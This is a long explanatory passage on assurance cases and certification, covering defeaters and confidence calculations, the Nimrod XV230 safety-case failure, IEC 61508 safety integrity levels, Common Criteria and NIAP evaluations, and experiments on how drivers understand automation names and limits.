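A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or the argument for it, may fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, according to what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For the letters, it could be another hospital's audit that found four serious errors per 1,000 drafts from the same version. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, for instance that the reviewers were tired and missed errors. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. The reviewers may have been right about all 3,000 drafts, but if those drafts came from a quiet month, they might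 not represent drafts written in winter.

Sometimes it's possible to calculate how much a defeater weakens a claim. Suppose the trial with planted errors shows that reviewers catch only two in three serious errors. Their 3,000 clean reviews are then equivalent to 2,000 perfect ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%. That is above the 0.1% in Goal 1, so the evidence no longer supports the claim, even though nobody has found a bad letter. The developer could weaken the claim to 0.15% or have the same reviewers check about 4,500 drafts, which would support the original claim if they found no serious errors.

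Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, an approach that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), limits authors to five kinds of building block, such as splitting a claim into parts or connecting a claim to evidence. It also says that, wherever possible, the sub-claims should guarantee that the claim above them is true. Authors then search for defeaters and record how they answered each one.

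They aim for "indefeasible" confidence. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* takes the idea from a puzzle in philosophy, in which somebody has reasons for a belief and the belief is true, but only by luck. One proposed remedy is to demand reasons so good that no new information would change the person's mind. Nobody can know what information will emerge, so Rushby settles for being unable to imagine any that would. This standard is demanding for a team that is good at imagining how it could be wrong, but a team already convinced that its product is safe could meet it without any effort.

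Authors can answer a defeater by showing that it is wrong, by changing the system or the argument, or by accepting it openly as a "residual doubt". According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), if a significant doubt remains and nobody can remove or reduce it, the case has failed to support its top claim. Assurance 2.0 doesn't set a threshold for significant doubt, so practitioners have to propose one for each system, based on its context and the risks of deploying it.

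Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess confidence from four directions: whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, how well the case has stood up to challenge, and what risks remain. They reject reducing these to a single measurement. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler alternative, the "Baconian probability", which produces a single score by counting doubts, or defeaters. A score of 4|5 means that four of the five listed defeaters are resolved. It isn't equivalent to 80%, and it doesn't show whether the remaining doubt is trivial or fatal. A case's authors can also raise the score by listing and resolving easy doubts, which *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls "confidence-inflating" defeaters.

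### Combining five claims at 95%

Suppose that each of Goals 2 to 6 has a 95% probability of being true, and that Goal 1 holds only if all five do. It would be natural to describe the whole argument as "95% confident". If the five are independent of one another, the probability that all of them are true is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774

or about 77%. Independence may be a bad assumption, since a careless developer could get several goals wrong at once. But there is a minimum that doesn't depend on it. Each goal has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is greatest when no two of them ever fail together, and then it is the sum of the five separate chances:

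P(all five true) ≥ 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75

At the other extreme, the five always fail together, and the joint probability is 95%. So the joint probability lies between 75% and 95%, whatever the dependence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses such limits, called Fréchet bounds, to combine confidence across sub-claims.

The independent case is very close to the worst one, so a developer gains little by proving independence and more by strengthening the goals. Guaranteeing 95% for all five together requires 99% for each. For Goal 2, that means about 4,600 clean drafts instead of 3,000. More drafts would not help with Goal 5, which depends on whether someone at the hospital changes the prompt. Longer arguments are also weaker when each sub-claim has the same grade. With twenty necessary sub-claims at 95%, the joint figure is about 36% if they are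 independent, and the guaranteed minimum is zero.

Even if every box in a diagram has earned the same high grade, a regulator should not give that grade to the top claim. The same problem affects system ratings that assessors build from component scores. A structured argument has an advantage over such ratings because a reader can count the boxes.

These sums also assume that the five goals are enough. If Goal 1 needs a sixth condition that nobody thought of, the calculation leaves out that condition's probability. Experience in aviation suggests that such an omission is the more serious risk. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. They blame failures to establish that the requirements dealt with every hazard. Before the two fatal crashes involving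 the Boeing 737's MCAS flight-control software, engineers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor.

Other attempts to put a number on an assurance case have done badly. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined a range of published techniques and knew of little evidence that any of them would give working safety engineers trustworthy results. The techniques' inventors usually offered one worked example with a plausible answer, but Graydon and Holloway constructed counterexamples with implausible ones. Rushby (2017) thinks the techniques failed because they treated a case as a collection of evidence and ignored its logic. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their newer method avoids the counterexamples, but they still treat the probability as secondary to sound logic and to challenging the case.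 They recommend it mainly to decide where more confidence is worth the cost.

### What happened to XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, and XV230 was the first to enter service with the Royal Air Force, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006, XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

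Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay low in the fuselage and ignited on a duct carrying hot air. The danger had built up in stages: the manufacturer fitted the original duct in about 1969, its successor added a second hot-air system in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment followed in about 1989. The bay had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew could not reach it.

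The safety case was meant to find problems like this. BAE Systems, the successor to the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to passages of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000. It produced a large volume of documents concluding that the aircraft was safe.

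BAE Systems identified the hazard, a catastrophic fire involving the hot-air duct, as number H73 in the analysis. But according to the review's executive summary, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups, so the two percentages overlap. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

Three organisations then passed the case along:

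- At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open.
- QinetiQ sent someone to the critical meeting without an adequate briefing, and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
- The Ministry's project team also failed to read the reports carefully and signed them off. It then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

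In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that both the handover and the sign-off took place one warm afternoon, over a PowerPoint presentation. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods at RAF Kinloss had no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was real evidence, but about younger aircraft. By the time of the safety case, the RAF was flying the Nimrods harder, maintenance was getting more difficult, and the Ministry kept postponing their retirement. In November 2004 the hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, when the project team still had about four months of work left on the safety case. The review considers that the rupture should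 have been a "wake up call", but people who were already sure the Nimrod was safe had little reason to reconsider.

### What the safety case got wrong

The reports accurately marked H73, the hazard that mattered most, as "Open". That marking limited what anybody could conclude, and a reader could have found it. But the project team and QinetiQ relied on the work appearing complete. In effect, they treated the sign-off as a system rating, and the detailed statements beneath it had no effect because nobody with the power to object had read them.

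The "Tolerable" rating was a different mistake. It applied to one hazard rather than the whole aircraft, and it was wrong. Even a well-scoped argument can create false confidence if nobody tries to refute it. An engineer assigned to challenge the rating would have asked how the crew could put out a fire in that bay, and there was no good answer.

A count of resolved hazards would have been little help. A manager who heard that 60% were closed might have thought the project was going well. According to Haddon-Cave, military safety cases commonly make the mistake of giving minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

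The review recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", to make clear that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. The armed services or their regulator, rather than contractors, would write them, keep them short, and give crews and maintainers a major role. Haddon-Cave endorsed a suggestion from Kelly and John McDermid, also of York, that the main claim should be that "the risks are controlled" and that authors should point out where they are not. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs in December 2009 that the government would create a military aviation authority.

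Haddon-Cave is also wary of diagrams. Some GSN charts were yards long, and in his speech he warns of "a false comfort in complexity". Kelly, who did much to develop GSN, has a similar list of traps. One is a diagram with the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and a pointer to the hazard log, when the real situation is messier. Hawkins's pump argument has nearly the same structure, so its quality depends on the quality of the log. In the Nimrod's case, a reader who followed the pointer in 2004 would have found H73 unfinished.

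### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem starts with the form of a safety case, which *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines as an argument for why a system is safe. People writing such an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook the rest. This confirmation bias can spread to the regulator, who reads the evidence as the developer ordered and framed it. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

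Leveson would rather have regulators require a specific process. Leveson argued on an engineers' mailing list in 2014 that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because developers don't choose which information to provide and can't leave out negative evidence.

A required process limits what developers can omit from a report, but people still have to carry it out, and they can do a required hazard analysis with the conclusion already in mind. The review found that the Nimrod project team did not follow its own Safety Management Plan, which was a required process. QinetiQ's sign-off also broke the relevant regulations.

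In the same thread, Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked why, if confirmation bias is such a great problem, the engineers who approve designs in civil aerospace do not suffer badly from it. Ladkin later added that some companies present the same material about the same equipment under both systems, and that the assessors Ladkin knew showed no systematic bias. This is one expert's impression of respected colleagues, and bias is hard to see from inside a profession. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) is more pessimistic and reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

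In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson found that one of Leveson's statements about accident rates under safety-case regimes didn't match published data, such as those for the North Sea, and that Leveson's paper gave too much space to the Nimrod. The second criticism is fair, because the Nimrod is famous for the failure of its safety case and so can show how a case fails but not how often cases fail.

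### Do assurance cases work?

Nobody has good evidence on whether assurance cases work. Graydon and Holloway complain that the inventors of confidence calculations offer examples instead of controlled experiments or historical studies, and the same complaint applies to much of the field. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins discuss Rinehart's 2017 review of the claimed benefits of assurance cases and find that basic questions about efficacy are still open. Researchers would first have to establish what needs safety cases are supposed to meet, then how the practice meets them or fails to, and finally which research methods could measure the result.

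Such studies would be difficult because major accidents are rare, and an industry that introduces safety cases may change its regulator and working practices at the same time. A researcher could more easily plant flaws in a set of arguments and see which format helps reviewers find them, though that would test how well reviewers read safety cases, not how safety cases affect accidents.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Most proposed repairs are meant to make someone look for reasons the system might be unsafe. In Hawkins's version, the author looks for challenges to each level of the argument before writing the next, so that a hazard can still affect the design. An independent reviewer examines the result, possibly several times during development. Hawkins also keeps the argument about risks separate from the argument about the quality of the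 evidence, because mixing them makes the main reasoning hard to follow. The 2021 edition of the GSN standard also changed the notation, adding a way to draw challenges into the diagram.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) likewise presents the search for defeaters as the defence against confirmation bias. For this to work, safety case authors have to keep the defeaters they reject. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the reason for dismissing each one, so that a reviewer can check it. Following this recommendation, the Nimrod team would have had to write down why a fire hazard that BAE Systems had left open was now "Tolerable". Language models could reduce the effort of the search, and *CoDefeater* (2024) tested how well they find defeaters in two case studies. But a longer list of doubts is only useful if someone has the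 time and authority to pursue them, and QinetiQ's representatives did not read the reports they already had.

These repairs are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin as well. Hawkins demonstrates the method on a simplified pump with three hazards, the kind of illustrative example that Graydon and Holloway found unconvincing. Of the repairs, independent challenge has the most direct support from the Nimrod case, because an adviser who had read the reports would have seen the open hazards. But the case also shows that hiring an independent adviser doesn't guarantee any challenge.

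The argument must also be kept up to date while the system is in use. Haddon-Cave criticized safety cases that were kept on shelves where front-line staff could not easily reach them. In the discharge-letter argument, a new prompt would require rechecking Goals 2 and 5, and a change in the mix of patients would require rechecking Goal 4. Ward staff may notice either change before the developer does. Hawkins suggests marking the claims that depend on how people operate a system, so that operators can find the parts that concern them. For the letters, this would mean telling the doctors which goals their actions could undermine and whom to call when they see that happening.

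## Safety integrity levels and Common Criteria certificates

Industrial safety equipment and security software both have numbered ratings that mean little without the document that sets out their scope. Safety integrity levels come from IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety equipment in places such as chemical plants and railways. Evaluation assurance levels come from the Common Criteria, an international system for checking the security of IT products. People often quote these levels without the scope, so buyers can make a mistake similar to that of the Nimrod's managers, who relied on a sign-off without reading the reports behind it.

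### A level for a function

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, published IEC 61508 in 1997. The standard covers safety functions, which are actions that put equipment into a safe state, or keep it there, when a particular dangerous event is about to happen, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers estimate how risky the equipment would be without the function and how much risk is tolerable. The function must reduce the risk to that tolerable level.

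A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four bands for how reliably a safety function must work. SIL 4 is the strongest safeguard level. Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?* gives the IEC's explanation that a SIL is "a property of a safety function rather than of a system".

The standard defines safety integrity levels on two scales. If equipment needs the safety function at most once a year, the level limits the probability that the function fails when needed. If it needs the function more often or all the time, the level limits dangerous failures per hour.

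| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Worst case allowed | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A safety integrity level can be stricter than a function needs. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, gives the example of the "dead man's handle" on British trains, a lever that the driver must hold down. If the driver collapses and lets go, the emergency brakes come on. The railway needs this function less than once a year, so at SIL 4 it would fail about once in 10,000 years. Ladkin considers that unnecessarily strict and thinks SIL 2 or 3 would be enough. The function still matters. In 2003, a driver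 near Waterfall, Australia, had a heart attack, the dead man's brake didn't activate, and seven people died.

### A worked example

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously about once in ten years, and the tank bursts unless a shutoff system works. The company will tolerate at most one burst in 5,000 years. The highest acceptable probability that the shutoff fails on demand is

(1/5,000) ÷ (1/10) = 0.002

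or 1 in 500. That is in the SIL 2 band.

The shutoff has a sensor, a controller and a valve, and all three must work. If their probabilities of failure are 0.0006, 0.0002 and 0.0008, each part is in the SIL 3 band. When probabilities are this small, the chance that at least one part fails is close to their sum, 0.0016. The three SIL 3 parts therefore make a SIL 2 function, which meets the company's target. The 61508 Association's *The IEC61508 Purchaser's hymn sheet* (2017), a guide for buyers, warns that it is not at all unusual for "SIL 3" parts to achieve only SIL 1 or SIL 2 together.

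The valve's figure depends on how often the valve is tested. A stuck valve goes unnoticed until the next test, so on average a fault stays hidden for half the time between tests. If 0.0008 assumes a test every year, testing every five years raises the figure to 0.004. The total becomes 0.0048, and the tank would burst about once in 2,100 years. The shutoff is still SIL 2, because each band covers a factor of ten, but it now misses the company's target by more than half.

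The more subsystems a system has, the further its rating can fall below theirs. Ladkin considers an air traffic control system with 100 independent subsystems, each at 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, the lowest rate the standard allows anyone to claim. The whole system can only be shown to reach 10⁻⁷, which is SIL 2, while typical targets for air traffic control are 10⁻⁸ or lower.

### What "SIL 3 certified" leaves out

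Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* explains that "SIL 3" on a single part is the highest level anyone can claim for a safety function that uses the part. A buyer can't tell from the phrase "SIL 3 certified" which function the assessor considered, how often the part needs testing or what else the function depends on. Omron's *Suppliers Are Quoting That Their Products Conform To IEC 61508* notes that even a design made entirely of suitable parts can fall short, for instance because someone installs one incorrectly. The certificate also doesn't come from the IEC, whose *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) states that the organisation "provides no marking procedure to indicate its approval".

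The report behind the certificate should give the reliability data and restrictions on use that are left out of the certificate. The 61508 Association calls a certificate without the data and the basis of the assessment "a waste of paper". It also points out that IEC 61508 doesn't require certificates for components. The standard does require evidence that suppliers manage safety properly, but buyers often forget to request it.

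According to the Association, almost all buyers choose a certified controller, although the controller is usually the most reliable part of the system even without a certificate. Fewer ask for a certified valve, and hardly anyone asks about the people, who are the least reliable part. This is a trade body's impression, not a survey finding, but it suggests that certificates can draw attention to the parts that need it least. Intertek (2026), which sells certification, says that a certificate may be misleading unless it is specific to a function, a SIL and a use.

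### Why software earns its level differently

Engineers can measure how often valves stick as they wear, but software doesn't wear out. A bug is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of two parts of a program wrongly accessing the same variable at the same time. Engineers call such failures systematic rather than random. Abbott Risk Consulting's *Application Notes 9* (2022) therefore divides safety integrity into a quantitative part for random hardware failures and a non-quantitative part for systematic failures.

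Testing could in principle supply a number for software too, but it would take too long. The SIL 3 limit for continuous use is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. By the rule of three, showing that software stays below this limit takes 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one machine. Running thousands of copies at once shortens the wait, but only if their inputs match those in real use. Ladkin cites two papers from 1993 which concluded that statistical testing can't feasibly show a software failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, and all four levels for continuous use require a rate below that.

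IEC 61508 therefore recommends methods for specifying, designing and checking software, with more rigorous methods at higher levels. Ladkin objects that nobody has shown that a particular development method produces a particular failure rate. Typical safety-critical code had about one error per 1,000 lines, and the best organisations managed about one per 25,000. Engineers can rarely say in advance which of those errors would be dangerous. So a "SIL 3" rating for software records how much care went into developing it, even though it looks like a measured failure rate.

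Careful development is even weaker evidence for learned models than for ordinary software. The recommended methods depend on people writing a specification and turning it into a design and then code, so that reviewers can compare each stage with the one before. A neural network gets its behaviour from training data, so reviewers could check every line of the training program and still not know how the network will respond to an unusual input. Khlaaf argues that techniques built around random hardware failures suit machine learning even less than ordinary software, and that borrowing established safety terms can give "a false sense of safety".

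Measurement is more practical for functions that act on demand. Reaching 95% confidence takes from about 30 failure-free trials for SIL 1 to about 30,000 for SIL 4, and a developer might be able to run that many on a model in a day. This is closer to Ladkin's recommendation to let developers use any method they like and require them to demonstrate the result. But the trials have to resemble real emergencies, and when a function is needed less than once a year, there are very few real emergencies to base them on.

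Another option is to keep the learned model out of the safety function. A model could run the chemical tank, and a simple pressure switch that the model can't override could shut the tank off. The SIL would then apply to the switch, so calling the model "SIL 3" would be wrong.

### How a Common Criteria certificate works

The Common Criteria (international standard ISO/IEC 15408) separates what an evaluator checks from how thoroughly they check it. The vendor chooses a product, or part of one, to submit, then writes a Security Target describing the product's security features, the setting the vendor assumes it will operate in and the vendor's claims about it. These can include a claim that the product meets a Protection Profile, which is a set of requirements for a category of products, such as firewalls. The vendor pays a commercial laboratory to do the evaluation, and a government body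 reviews the laboratory's work.

The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) records the thoroughness.

| Level | Official name | Roughly what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests of the product against its specification |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Design information and a basic search for vulnerabilities |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller tests and checks on how the developer works |
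| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | More detailed design and at least some source code |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a more precise notation |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A more rigorous design and a harder search for vulnerabilities |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical proof about the design |

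A function at SIL 3 should fail less often than one at SIL 2, but a product at evaluation assurance level 4 (EAL4) isn't necessarily more secure than one at EAL2. A higher EAL means that evaluators checked the product's claims more thoroughly, partly by looking for weaknesses that more capable attackers could exploit. It doesn't mean that the claims cover what a buyer needs. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* gives the example of a customer who needs software that always paints the screen black. A vendor could write software that very reliably paints the screen red and get it evaluated at EAL4, and the evaluation would be sound even though the software would be useless to that customer.

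### Windows 2000 at EAL4

Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, wrote that essay after Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002. Microsoft (2002) announced that the certificate covered the "broadest set of real-world scenarios" that any operating system had achieved. Its press release quoted an analyst as saying that certification to such high levels should be a top criterion for all software purchases. The release gave the level but did not name the Protection Profile.

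That profile was the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). It assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covered accidental or casual attempts to breach security. The agency wrote that the profile was not meant to protect against determined attacks by hostile and well-funded attackers. It also assumed that any other computer the system communicated with was under the same management and security policy, which rules out the internet. Shapiro's translation for ordinary users began, "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail".

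Shapiro's complaint about hostile users needs a small correction, because the assumptions behind the Windows 2000 evaluation left some room for misbehaving staff. *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US body that oversees Common Criteria evaluations, describes the expected setting as "a relatively benign environment" but adds that ordinary users may try to get around the security controls. The assumptions did exclude malicious administrators and untrusted networks.

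Shapiro is less convincing on the depth of the evaluation. Shapiro claims that EAL4 doesn't require anyone to examine the software, and compares it to an audit in which nobody checks the numbers. According to NIAP's report, the laboratory ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations and wrote further tests for areas the suite covered poorly. Shapiro was also developing a rival operating system and expected it to reach EAL7. The criticism of the profile doesn't depend on either point, because even a perfect evaluation would have tested Windows only against the threats in the profile.

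The limits were public but easy to miss. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a mailing-list post whose subject line may have been a joke, Shapiro (2002) complained of "grade inflation" in the profile itself, which described the risk in its setting as "moderate". A buyer who read beyond the press release could still have formed too favourable an impression. In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) disagreed with how people used Shapiro's essay but agreed that people often overstate what an EAL shows about a product's security. Neither writer counted how many buyers overestimated a product's security in this way.

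The certificate also lasted much longer than the tested configuration was likely to stay in use. The laboratory tested Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one additional fix, so any customer who installed a later security update was running a different configuration. The entry *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886* in sec-certs' certificate database shows that the certificate was valid until September 2012, almost ten years after the evaluation.

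### Whoever writes the scope

The NSA's profile required only EAL3. Microsoft paid for a deeper evaluation and got a higher rating, but the profile's assumptions about attackers stayed the same. Microsoft also had some functions evaluated that the profile didn't require, such as virtual private networking. It had little choice of profile. Shapiro concedes that the NSA's was the most complete one available for operating systems and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better.

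Vendors had more freedom when they didn't use a profile. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead*, a security vendor's blog post, says that companies typically submitted a narrow part of a product, then advertised the high level without mentioning how little of the product it covered. For instance, a router maker could leave the remote administration page out of the evaluation and earn EAL4 for the rest. The certificate would be accurate, but an attacker could still break in through that page. ISO/IEC warns in the standard that evaluating irrelevant security properties can produce "meaningless evaluation results".

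A serious objection to bounded claims is that a vendor can restrict them to easy cases. The vendor of the discharge-letter product could limit its claim to planned operations with one night in hospital, where letters are short and errors rare. It could then fill in all seven parts of the claim honestly and report an error rate of 0.1%. A careful reader would see the restriction but wouldn't know how the product performs on harder cases, or whether the vendor tested the product on those first and left them out.

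### NIAP's change to fixed profiles

The obvious remedy is to have someone else write the scope. Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology* reports that under the old US scheme, two laboratories could get very different results for the same product, depending on what they decided to measure. The levels also became a selling point. Corsec's *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* describes an "arms race" that made evaluations slower and more expensive, because higher levels require more evidence. In the 2000s, an EAL4 evaluation could cost $300,000 to $750,000 and take one to two years.

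NIAP stopped accepting EAL-based evaluations in 2013, as Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing* records. Products must now conform to a Protection Profile for their type. Groups of government officials, vendors, laboratories and other experts write the profiles, which specify both the requirements and the tests. NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023) notes that US policy requires commercial security products to go through this programme before they can protect national security systems. Vendors that want to sell products for this use therefore can't avoid the profile by choosing an easier scheme.

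Under this system, a vendor can no longer raise its level by doing more paperwork on weak requirements, and two products that meet the same profile are easier to compare. But people can still ignore the scope and take "NIAP certified" to mean "secure", as they did with "EAL4". Keyfactor's *Common Criteria Evaluation* explains that some evaluations against the newer profiles still carry the label "EAL 1", which readers can mistake for a low grade even though it is what the profile requires.

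Vendors also had some choice within the new system, because a product with several functions can fall under several profiles. In February 2025 NIAP updated its rules to require that an evaluation include a product's core functionality, meaning "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, by the testing laboratory atsec, says NIAP may now question a vendor if its product connects to wireless networks but the evaluation leaves that out. This rule is a good answer to scope selection because it ties the scope to what the advertising leads buyers to expect.

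### What a fixed scope costs

NIAP says that profiles make evaluations faster, cheaper and more predictable. That is plausible for an ordinary firewall, though NIAP's figures lack an independent comparison. New technology takes longer to certify. NIST, the US standards agency, published its main standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers in August 2024. *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025), a presentation by NIAP's director, sets out a plan to add the new algorithms to the profiles during 2025 and to get tested products to users only late in the 2026 fiscal year. Vendors needed some of that time to build the products, but they also couldn't get them certified until the profiles included the algorithms.

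A fixed scope may also suit a product poorly. NIAP had 52 profiles in 2025, and 48% of its 81 evaluations in the 2024 fiscal year were of network devices. A company with an unusual product may find no suitable profile and have to wait for one. NIAP also requires exact conformance, so a vendor can't drop requirements, add its own, or use the certificate to show that its product has stronger protection. Some buyers need more than the profile requires. Rolf notes that the programme for protecting classified information can require secure settings that are optional for ordinary NIAP certification.

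Profiles also need updating. Common Criteria (2025) issued the test instructions for version 4.0 of the network-device profile in November 2025. According to Apple, NIAP reviews a certificate after two years and archives it once its maintenance period ends, while the international list may keep it for five years. In May 2025 NIAP revised its rules on which known vulnerabilities keep a product off its list, as atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation* describes. These rules would have prevented a certificate like the one for Windows 2000 from staying current for a decade.

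The European Union kept graded labels. Its Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, replaced national schemes on 27 February 2025, and evaluations already under way had until February 2026 to finish. A certificate is either "substantial" or "high", depending on how thoroughly the evaluators looked for exploitable vulnerabilities. Many vendors can still write their own Security Target without a protection profile, so a European buyer who sees "high" needs to find out what the evaluators examined.

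The value of an independent scope depends on how well its author understands the way people will use the product. The NSA had no reason to make the test easy for Microsoft, but its 1999 profile reproduced requirements from 1985, and by 2002 many customers were connecting Windows to the internet. A health service could probably write a good profile for discharge letters, because it knows which wards need them and which errors harm patients. NIAP's marketing rule would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, since companies advertise chatbots for almost any task that involves writing.

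## Experiments on how people read names, labels and stated limits

Researchers have counted how many people misread driver-assistance features and have run experiments on labels for AI products. Shapiro and Jarvis made no such count for buyers of products with the Windows 2000 certificate. Most of the label experiments measured whether a label raised trust, not whether the product deserved it. A label that raises trust everywhere doesn't make trust better placed, because that requires people to rely on a system more where the evidence supports it and less where it doesn't.

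### Five names for Level 2

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone in 2018. Each driver heard two randomly chosen brand names from a set of five for Level 2 features, with no mention of the manufacturer or what the features did. Teoh then asked which behaviours would be safe while each feature was on.

*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports how people interpreted the names of five driving features, all of which need an attentive driver. Of those asked about Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names, which included "Super Cruise" and "Traffic Jam Assist". Six percent thought they could take a nap with Autopilot on, compared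 with 3% for the others. About 800 people answered for each name, which gives a margin of error of roughly 3.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap in the hands-off answers.

Because Teoh assigned the names at random, the survey is good evidence that a name alone changes what people believe. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, since few respondents had driven a car with such a feature. The hands-off answer was also less wrong for Cadillac's Super Cruise, which monitors the driver's gaze instead of their hands.

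The features all have the same SAE level, so the level can't explain the difference between them. But Teoh didn't test "Level 2" as a name, and it might mislead people too. It does confuse experts. In Streetsblog's *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, Koopman points out that a survey meant to test drivers on SAE's definition of "self-driving" used a term that SAE's standard prohibits.

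### When somebody explains the limits

Owners usually get more information about a system than its name. IIHS also describes a study in which 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes and had to explain what the dashboard showed. Half first received a brief introduction to the icons. Most of the untrained group had trouble telling when lane centring had switched off. Many of the trained group could tell, but often couldn't say why it had happened. Most people in both groups struggled to understand what the car was doing when a vehicle ahead was still too far away to detect, even though the dashboard was displaying this limit at the time.

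Experience doesn't reliably correct a mistaken first impression. AAA Foundation's *Impact of information on consumer understanding of a partially automated driving system* describes brief training for 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. Before driving the car, they differed in their understanding of the system and their confidence in it. Many of those differences persisted after the drive, and some grew.

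The most detailed evidence on operational design domains comes from *Levels of What?* (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2021). The researchers took 20 drivers around the San Francisco Bay area for about 90 minutes each, in a car that seemed to have two automated modes but was controlled by a hidden driver in the back seat. The Level 2 mode was available everywhere, and the Level 4 mode only in slow, dense traffic. The researchers explained these limits in writing and aloud, first in an interview room and again in the car.

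After the drive, all 20 participants understood that Level 2 needed constant attention and that Level 4 didn't. They were much less reliable about where each mode worked. One thought Level 2 was mostly for congestion and Level 4 was probably better for cruising speeds, which is nearly the reverse of the truth. Some thought the Level 4 mode could read traffic lights and signs, which it couldn't. Some also complained about a lack of clear directions on what each mode did, despite the two briefings.

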